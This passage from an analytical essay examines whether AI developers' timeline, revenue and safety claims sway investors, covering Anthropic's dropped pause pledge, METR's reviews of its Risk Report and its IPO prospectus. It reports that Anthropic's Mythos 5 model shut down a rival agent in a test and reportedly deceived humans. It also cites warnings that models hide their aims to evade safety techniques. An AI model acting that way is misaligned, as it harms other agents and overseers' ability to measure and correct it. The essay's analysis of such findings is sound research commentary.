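Amodei's forecast became slightly more cautious during a much larger funding round. Hassabis, who had no round to close, did not change his. Altman's claims are harder to assess because they can't be placed on one scale. His 2024 claim was about superintelligence, his January 2025 claim was about AGI, and his October 2025 claim was about an automated researcher. The January 2025 claim does sound more confident than the 2024 one.

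### Revenue forecasts and results

Developers also give investors revenue forecasts, which investors can check within a year or two. The press has reported many of these forecasts from leaked documents and unnamed sources.

| Company and year | Forecast, with the date it was made or reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1 billion (an early projection by Altman), $3.7 billion (September 2024) | $3.7 billion |
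| OpenAI, 2025 | $11.6 billion (September 2024), $12.7 billion (March 2025) | $13.07 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $25.6 billion (autumn 2024) | $12.4 billion in the first half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.2 billion base case, up to $3.7 billion (February 2025), $4.7 billion (late 2025) | $4.59 billion |
| Anthropic, 2027 | $12 billion base case, up to $34.5 billion (February 2025) | $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |

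The OpenAI forecasts come from Hu and Cai, Fortune (2024), Quartz (2025) and The Decoder. OpenAI's results for 2024 and 2025 come from audited accounts described in Tolomia's *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (2026), and its 2026 results come from the research firm Sacra. The Anthropic forecasts come from Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025), Victor and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Projects Soaring Growth to $34.5 Billion in 2027 Revenue* (2025) and The Decoder (2025).

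Most of these forecasts were too low. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was more than twice its base case and 24% above the top of the range it gave early that year, though its later forecast for 2025 was 2% too high. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's 2026 revenue would pass its most optimistic forecast for all of 2027 about a week after the end of September.

The Information reported in December 2023 that Anthropic expected to end 2024 with annualized revenue of more than $850 million. The company reached about $1 billion. OpenAI's forecast of $3.7 billion in revenue for 2024 is less impressive than it looks, because the press reported it in late September, when most of the year had passed.

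Some of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from one of its investors, SoftBank, which paid it $867 million that year, according to Tolomia. If all of that counted as revenue, OpenAI's revenue from other sources was $12.2 billion, slightly less than it had forecast in March. The forecast may have included SoftBank's purchases, though, since SoftBank had promised to spend $3 billion a year.

OpenAI has also missed targets. It fell short of several monthly sales goals in early 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Decoder (2026) adds that ChatGPT missed OpenAI's goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Yet OpenAI can miss its newer, higher sales targets and still beat an older forecast. If its sales stay at their second-quarter level, its revenue for 2026 will be $25.8 billion, just above the figure it gave investors in 2024.

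Cost forecasts were less reliable. Victor and Palazzolo report that Anthropic used $5.6 billion of cash in 2024 and expected to cut that by nearly half in 2025. According to Financial Express, its operating loss instead rose from $2.98 billion to $8.06 billion. Operating loss differs from cash use because it includes non-cash costs such as employee shares, but a rise this large suggests that spending grew more than Anthropic had planned. OpenAI forecast its 2024 loss more accurately, predicting $5 billion against an actual loss of $5.09 billion.

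#### Forecasts that rose before share sales

Revenue forecasts fit the prediction about funding rounds better than timeline claims do. In late 2025, Anthropic forecast up to $70 billion of revenue for 2028. By August 2026, as it prepared to list, that forecast had risen to $190 billion to $200 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026). OpenAI told investors in 2024 that its revenue would reach $100 billion in 2029, and a year later it moved the date to 2028. In February 2026, a month before OpenAI closed its $122 billion round, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was forecasting more than $280 billion for 2030.

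But results had also changed. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were already running at $68 billion a year, so its old forecast for 2028 was out of date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) had found no company that grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue as fast as OpenAI planned to. Anthropic's revenue grew through much of that range in the first nine months of 2026.

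Before its listing, Anthropic also told investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) expected professional investors to treat this figure as a kind of mission statement and build their own models of the next five years or so, but thought small investors were more likely to take it literally. Even $200 billion of revenue would be less than 1% of that market.

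The good record of revenue forecasts comes from two very successful companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Few people now look up the forecasts of companies such as Inflection and Adept, so the record is incomplete in the way that misleads investors in Jehiel's model. Developers that expect to raise money again soon also have a reason to give a base case they can beat. The record does show that OpenAI and Anthropic were not inflating their near-term sales forecasts, but it provides little evidence about AGI, because neither company needed AGI to meet them.

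### How outside forecasts have fared

Developers' claims can be compared with forecasts from people who have nothing to sell. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, and soon becomes far more capable than people. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro.

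In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what happened. Progress on the measures they had predicted numerically was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months. The scenario overestimated the speed of progress, but by much less than its critics expected.

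The group has since changed its forecasts in both directions:

- In January 2026 it expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, and put superintelligence at 2034.
- In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- In August the forecasts became slightly shorter again, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained.
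- In November the group concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The November change came mainly from an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that speedup by November had been less than 4%.

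The AI Futures Project published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not say with confidence why its model had been wrong. Some of its supporting calculations also extend trends that Anthropic reported about its own staff and research shortly before selling shares to the public, so its forecasts are not fully independent of Anthropic's claims. But the project sells no shares, and it lengthened its timelines when progress was disappointing and shortened them when progress sped up.

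#### Panels that expected a longer wait

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. The institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

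The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Including the chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' overall probabilities were roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. By that standard, Amodei's forecast of one to two years looks extremely optimistic.

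But panels like this have repeatedly underestimated AI:

- In an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported. AI systems did so in July 2025.
- The 2026 panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Experts said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.
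- *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each. The experts put the chance by 2027 at only 10%.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium problems. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two independent groups confirmed it within a day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

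An investor who used these panels to discount developers' claims would therefore have discounted them too much, at least for mathematics and software. The panel's later dates for AGI could still be right, because its definition of AGI covers every office occupation. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Hassabis had similarly distinguished at Davos between work that a computer can check and work that it cannot.

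The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, and some members would probably give earlier dates now, though perhaps not much earlier. Over the nine months to spring 2026, 74% of members who answered both times barely changed their view of AI's likely impact by 2040.

### The "deep hype" account

Belsunces Gonçalves gives a sociological account in which investors keep funding AGI because of "deep hype", the promise that it will transform civilisation at some indefinite time. Hype about a particular product fades when the product disappoints, but nobody can show that a promise with no date has failed, so money and attention keep coming.

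On this account, uncertainty helps developers raise money. People disagree about what AGI is, what it will do, when it will arrive and how it will make money, so each investor can imagine a version worth funding. Developers fill the gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies presented with the authority of science. Warnings that AGI might destroy humanity also help, because they make it seem powerful and close. Like the argument in Taylor's essay on timelines, this account could hold even if nobody is lying.

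Some of the predictions were vague. Altman's "few thousand days" could mean 3,000 days, which end in December 2032, or 5,000, which end in 2038, and he added that it might take longer, so investors can't hold him to it for many years. The long dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft over what would count as AGI also shows that the term can be defined in different ways.

Other claims are much easier to check. Musk gave dates that have passed. Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level AI can be checked at the end of 2027, and Altman's goal of an automated researcher in March 2028. Legg chose 2028 in 2011, so his forecast hardly fits the description of an "ever-receding" horizon.

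The account also assumes much of what it sets out to explain. Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as technically unfeasible, and so reads confident statements about it as fictions. If AGI is close, developers who sincerely expect it would make many of the same statements. The paper is theoretical and does not compare what developers say while raising money with what they say at other times. It also makes a dating error, placing an open letter of March 2023 six days after a Senate hearing that took place that May.

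Belsunces Gonçalves says that deep hype often keeps investment flowing "without delivering tangible progress". OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit that description, because their revenue grew faster than they had told investors to expect. It may fit some neolabs better, since they have no sales and choose their own milestones.

Under the deep hype account, promises and warnings both count as hype, as do near and distant dates, so almost nothing a developer says could be evidence against it. The deadlines of 2027 and 2028 offer a fairer test. The account will be more convincing if developers miss those deadlines, set later ones, and still raise money on equally good terms without better products or sales.

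## Whether safety claims attract capital

Developers that expect to build AGI also tell investors something about its dangers. They make three different claims, which give investors different reasons to buy:

- "We will build it safely" is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. If it is right, the investor's company avoids a ruinous accident. The claim also appeals to people who want their money to make AI less dangerous. Nobody can check it when they invest.
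- "Our present systems pose little risk" is a claim about models that outsiders can examine, at least in part. Business customers and regulators care about it, so it affects sales in the next year or two.
- "This technology is dangerous" sounds like a reason not to buy. But a weak technology could not do that much harm, so an investor may take the warning as evidence of power, or of the speaker's honesty.

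An investor who cares only about money has little reason to pay for protection from human extinction. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Suppose that, if all goes well, $100 of a developer's shares will be worth $150 and $100 of government bonds will be worth $105. If everyone dies, both are worthless. The shares are the better buy whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%, so a promise to reduce that chance doesn't affect the decision.

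An accident that ruins only the developer is different, because the bonds keep their value. If the developer cuts the chance of such an accident from 10% to 2%, the average value of the shares rises from $135 to $147. Investors should therefore pay more attention to these accidents than to the catastrophes that worry safety researchers most, unless they believe their own money can make a catastrophe less likely.

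### The unilateralist's curse

People who all want AI to be safe may still disagree about whether a new developer would help. If any of them can start one without the others' consent, the most hopeful person effectively decides. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) analyses situations like this, in which any of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each acts only if they judge that it would do more good than harm. The action then happens too often, because only one person has to overestimate its value.

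Suppose five developers are each considering a project whose true value to the world is one unit below zero. Each estimates that value independently, with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A developer goes ahead if it overestimates the value by more than one unit, which has a 16% chance of happening. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%.

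In general, if *V* is the true value, *N* is the number of developers and *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*:

chance that someone goes ahead = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

| Developers able to act | Chance that at least one starts the harmful project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

As with the winner's curse, the trouble comes from acting on the highest of several estimates, even though none of these developers is greedy or biased. But unlike an investor who suffers the winner's curse and loses their own money, a unilateralist who makes this mistake harms everyone.

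#### How capital can make the curse worse

Bostrom and colleagues left money out of their model, but it can be added. Suppose investors fund any developer that goes ahead, and each developer values that funding as much as it values half a unit of good to the world. A developer will then go ahead with a project even if it thinks the project is slightly harmful. Each has a 31% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one does rises from 58% to 84%. If each values the funding as much as a full unit of good, that chance rises to 97%.

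Capital can also attract new founders. If the prospect of funding raises the number of developers from five to ten, the chance is 82% even when none of them cares about the money.

Once one developer has started, another that thought the project harmful may join in, reasoning that it will happen anyway and that a careful participant is better than none. Anthropic's strategy relies partly on such reasoning. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible developer raises standards across the industry. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply to a critic in which Amodei wrote that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Staying there takes a great deal of capital, so someone who accepts the argument has a safety reason to invest more.

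#### What weakens it

The need for capital could also restrain developers, since none can train a frontier model without investors' consent. If the project in the example needed approval from three of five investors, each judging its value to the world as accurately as the developers do, it would have only a 3% chance of going ahead. But most investors judge whether a project will be profitable for them.

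Developers can also correct for the curse themselves by asking, before they act, what a project is probably worth if nobody else is willing to start it. Bostrom and colleagues worked out the best rule for a case in which projects' true values average zero and vary as much as the errors in developers' estimates. With four developers, each should go ahead only if it estimates the value at one unit or more. For a project that is really worth minus one, this rule cuts the chance that someone starts it from about 50% to 9%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues on these grounds that whether a group suffers from the curse depends on how its members reason.

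Shared errors weaken this curse, as they do the winner's curse. If all five developers made exactly the same error, the chance would fall to 16%, the same as for one developer.

The example also assumes the project is harmful. If its true value were one unit above zero, someone would almost certainly start it, and the world would be better off. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this the main objection to their argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. The curse matters only if frontier AI is a bad project, and neither reply establishes whether it is.

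### Anthropic's early backers

Anthropic's early funding is the clearest case of a safety claim attracting money. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had funded research on catastrophic risks for years, led its 2021 round. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX provided most of a $580 million round. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money available. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Anthropic had no product on sale during either round.

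Investors like these can sensibly pay more than a share is worth. Someone who would otherwise donate $20 million to safety research could pay $100 million for shares worth $80 million and consider the extra $20 million well spent. They would have to believe that the developer will make AI safer, which others with the same aim might dispute.

Both investors could also expect a profit, so it is hard to tell how much either gave up for safety. FTX's investment did make a profit, but not for FTX's owners. The exchange collapsed in November 2022 after misusing its customers' money, and in 2024 its administrators sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, more than twice what FTX had paid.

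The 2021 and 2022 rounds supplied about 0.5% of the money Anthropic had raised by June 2026. Investors with a special interest in safety helped the company start, but their interest cannot explain its later funding. The later investors were mainly funds, cloud companies and others with ordinary commercial reasons to invest.

### Safe Superintelligence

SSI makes an even stronger safety claim than Anthropic, since it plans to sell nothing but a safe superintelligence. When Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders announced the company in 2024, they said that having a single product would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. They also promised to advance AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

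SSI has raised billions of dollars, but there is no visible evidence that its safety claims attracted the money. Thinking Machines Lab made no comparable promise and also raised billions before it had a product. Investors valued SSI more highly than they had valued Thinking Machines at that stage, but Sutskever's scientific record could explain the difference. Nvidia may have learned something about SSI's safety work before it invested, but it has not published what it saw.

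SSI's pitch also has a financial appeal unrelated to safety. A company with no products doesn't have to report disappointing sales, and investors who share its aim may be willing to wait longer. If its research produces a safe superintelligence, its owners would also become extremely rich.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, listed levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

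Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not establish clearly whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous and more powerful models existed by the time such trials finished.
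- The US government had become more concerned with competitiveness and growth than with safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

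The unilateralist's curse also applies to a joint pause, because any one developer can spoil it. Suppose a pause by all five developers would be worth one unit to the world, and each estimates that value with the same errors as before. There is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly judges the pause harmful and refuses to join. A developer that wants a pause therefore has good reason to ask governments to enforce one.

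That is a better argument for seeking a joint pause than for giving up a unilateral one. A leading developer could sometimes pause for a few months without losing its lead, and uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous can be a reason to stop as well as to continue. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that people relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that Anthropic can change any part of the new policy at any time.

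Anthropic kept some obligations. It now publishes goals for its safety work and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside experts must review under certain conditions. Anthropic says the old policy worked in some respects, because it pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons and because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

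Investors did not visibly object to the change. Anthropic's May funding round valued it at 2.5 times its February valuation, but its sales were growing so fast that investors could easily have penalized or rewarded the change without a noticeable effect on that increase. If investors had thought there was a 10% chance that the old promise would force a pause costing shareholders $50 billion, dropping it would have added $5 billion to the company's value on average. That is about 0.5% of the $965 billion valuation in May, which is too small to detect.

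### METR's reviews of present risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gave investors a claim about the present that outsiders could examine. Part of the report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several lesser forms of misalignment.

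According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" in February to "low". In one controlled experiment, where several AI agents competed in a shared workspace, its Mythos 5 model shut down a rival agent.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

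Investors pay for models to improve, so safety that comes from a model's limited capabilities is awkward for them, because it disappears as the model gets better. A developer whose safety came from good safeguards could hope to stay safe as its models became more capable.

The review was limited because METR's researchers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The publication of such critical conclusions suggests that Anthropic did not use its veto to protect its image, at least in this case.

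METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This finding can count against a safety claim while supporting a timeline claim. Investors could take it as good news, since a model that speeds up research may help Anthropic stay ahead of its rivals.

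METR published the first review six days before Anthropic filed its prospectus and the second in the weeks before the listing. The listing went ahead, and press coverage of it mentions no large investor withdrawing because of METR's findings. Investors may have considered the reviews and decided that a low present risk was good enough.

### A public statement against Anthropic

On November 18, just before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some other signers wanted AI development to go faster. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while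 racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment to pause. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

The statement challenged Anthropic's safety reputation just as the company was selling shares to the public, so of these cases it is the closest to a test of whether investors value that reputation. Buyers still valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion that L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) had mentioned as the highest estimate in October. The statement may have lowered the valuation somewhat, but AI shares in general had also fallen that autumn.

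The statement also contained little that was new to investors. Anthropic had dropped its commitment nine months earlier and had described its plans for self-improving AI in its prospectus. If investors disliked either, the price they were willing to pay should have reflected it before November 18.

### What Anthropic told shareholders about danger

Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages of its October prospectus to list risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length alone means little because, as Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock market listings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

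Some of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 were very unusual. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it said people inside the company shared. It also said its models might act harmfully "at scale without human intervention", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, so Anthropic might become less able to measure whether they were safe. The company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

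Anthropic increasingly uses its models to do its research, including its safety research. It warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or pass on flaws to its successors, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. Yet using AI to build better AI is also its business plan, and according to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

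It also warned them that safety measures might slow its progress. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* had advised investors to look for this in the prospectus, because stronger safeguards could delay new products or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. Shareholders could therefore lose money from safety precautions as well as from accidents.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote very little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The gap exists largely because a prospectus is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Anthropic therefore described harm to others mainly as a source of lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation. This is useful to shareholders, but it leaves out most of the harm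 a catastrophe would do.

### Whether talk of danger is marketing

Some critics think developers talk about danger because it helps them sell. On this view, a warning that AI could end humanity advertises the product's power and makes the developer seem responsible. The State of AI, an industry news site, argues that Anthropic has given up very little by discussing existential risk for five years, because this set it apart from other laboratories. One researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 was drawn by its reputation for safety. If good researchers prefer such a company, talk of danger can raise its value even if investors ignore the warnings.

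Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes the opposite suspicion, that developers call for slower progress because they want to reduce their enormous spending. The same warning is unlikely to be both a way to raise more money and an excuse to spend less, though different developers could have different motives.

Warnings can also hurt a company, because they invite regulation. In June 2026 Amodei publicly argued that the government should have the power to block the release of AI models, and he says Anthropic was intensely attacked for it. A company that only wanted to sound impressive could have warned about AI without proposing a power that could stop its own sales.

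Regulation may, however, benefit a leading developer if its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. If new rules cost every developer $1 billion a year, Anthropic would pay about 1.5% of its yearly revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, while Thinking Machines would pay around ten times its revenue. A leading developer would gain much less from a rule that blocked its best model.

In the same reply, Amodei listed other decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. Anthropic refused to sell to companies controlled from China. It also had its new Mythos class of models in February 2026, but didn't make them generally available until June, after it had improved its safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this delay probably used up much of a several-month lead. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than words, because a company that cared only about profit would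 have found them harder to justify. thezvi accepts that the decisions were costly, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

The warnings in the prospectus are weaker evidence of sincerity, because the law requires companies to disclose risks to their business. They also protect the company, since shareholders who lose money will find it harder to claim they weren't warned. Leaving out extinction would have been legally risky after what Anthropic's own people had said about it. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put it at more than 10% within the next decade, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

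Comparing what Anthropic tells different audiences is more useful. thezvi, who read the company's prospectus closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger, and treats most failures of control as ordinary business problems. If talk of extinction helped to sell shares, Anthropic should have emphasized it there. Lawyers may have insisted on the milder language, but the people preparing the sale evidently did not think shareholders needed to hear more about extinction.

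Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low and that his worry was about future superintelligence. This is consistent with his estimate of the chance of extinction. Investors therefore shouldn't assume that a developer who warns about AI in general is admitting that its present products are unsafe, or that a good safety record today supports its promises about later systems.

### Whether customers pay for safety

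Safety could attract capital indirectly if customers pay more for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies bear the cost when the model gives bad advice. Both the agencies and the developer can reduce such errors through more safety training.

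The cost of producing one unit of an agency's service is:

*a* + *b* ÷ *n*^*β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how much accidents add to costs, *n* is the effective amount of safety training data and *β* measures how quickly more data helps. If *β* is one half, an agency with accident costs of $8 million needs four times as much data to cut them to $4 million, and 16 times as much to cut them to $2 million.

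The developer bears none of these costs, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge the agencies more for a safer model. However, it may invest too little. Suppose safety training would cost the developer $60 million and save ten agencies $10 million each, or $100 million in total. If the developer can negotiate additional fees worth only half of those savings, it would receive $50 million and lose $10 million. It would therefore not do the training, even though the agencies together would gain by paying its full cost.

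The agencies, by contrast, tend to do more safety training of their own than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower costs let each take business from its rivals. Tsoy also found that a legal minimum level of safety would raise investment, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

This supports the idea that a claim about present risk can be worth money to investors. But the model has only one developer, ignores catastrophic risks and has not been tested against real prices. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection from a catastrophe. An agency that paid extra to make extinction less likely would bear the whole cost, while its competitors would benefit just as much.

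There is little evidence from real customers, and some of it suggests that they dislike strict safeguards. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate questions, and Amodei says that competitors sometimes advertise their models as more permissive. A biologist who switches to a rival model is choosing usefulness over a safeguard that mainly protects other people.

Safety is also hard for customers to compare. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's advice that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. A model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on a test that counts refusals, yet fail to direct a person in crisis to help. A hospital might therefore pay more for the less safe of two models because it scored better.

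Anthropic had no obvious valuation premium before its listing, since investors had paid less per dollar of revenue for Anthropic in May than for OpenAI in March. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that a premium would show that the market prefers safety to speed, but it could just as well reflect Anthropic's sales.

Anthropic's sales grew more than fourfold in early 2026, while it was withholding Mythos from most customers. Its safeguards did not prevent this growth. Customers may have bought Claude because they trusted it, or simply because it was good at writing code.

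## What the 2026 stock market listing and funding rounds revealed

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, while OpenAI was raising money privately. Investors in both companies received new figures they could check. If overoptimistic claims had led private investors to overpay, prices should have fallen when those figures came out.

### What a public listing changes

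Before a US company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC, the main part of which is the prospectus. A company of Anthropic's size must include three years of audited income statements, though figures for recent quarters may be unaudited. The SEC's staff can ask for changes but do not vouch for the final document. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the SEC has not passed judgement on its accuracy.

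The law relies instead on investors to sue. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even if it was careful, but its directors and the banks that ran the sale can avoid liability by proving that they investigated properly. People who buy shares in a private round usually have to prove fraud, meaning that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

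An investor might pay $83 for a share that falls to $60 after a false statement in the prospectus comes to light. The investor could then claim up to $23, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. For all 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's offering, the maximum would be about $26 billion. Such a statement can cost a company far more than the $400,000 that two investment advisers paid the SEC over AI washing.

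This protection is weaker for people who buy on the stock exchange. In a 2023 case about the software company Slack, the Supreme Court ruled that buyers can sue under Section 11 only over shares they can trace to the registration statement. Anthropic's employees and some other holders could sell up to 316 million existing shares on the first day of trading, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Someone who bought on Nasdaq that day may be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering rather than from these holders.

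Forecasts also get less legal protection in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. A 1995 law shields listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes IPOs. Companies therefore tend to leave revenue forecasts out of the prospectus, although courts can still reject a claim if the company specifically warned buyers about what went wrong. Anthropic did cite an outside estimate that AI would add a total of $22.5 trillion to the world economy through 2031, and considered that figure probably too low, Mint reports.

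In the 2015 Omnicare case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it did not believe the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that investors would expect to know. An overoptimistic founder is therefore at risk mainly if the company knew of contrary evidence and didn't disclose it.

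A listing also lets anyone with a brokerage account buy shares and lets pessimists sell them short. By Miller's argument, short selling should bring down prices that only optimists had been setting.

### Two ways to count Anthropic's shares

A listed company is usually valued at its share price multiplied by its outstanding shares, meaning those that already exist. A "fully diluted" valuation also counts shares the company has promised or may issue later. News reports used both measures for Anthropic, which makes its valuation hard to follow.

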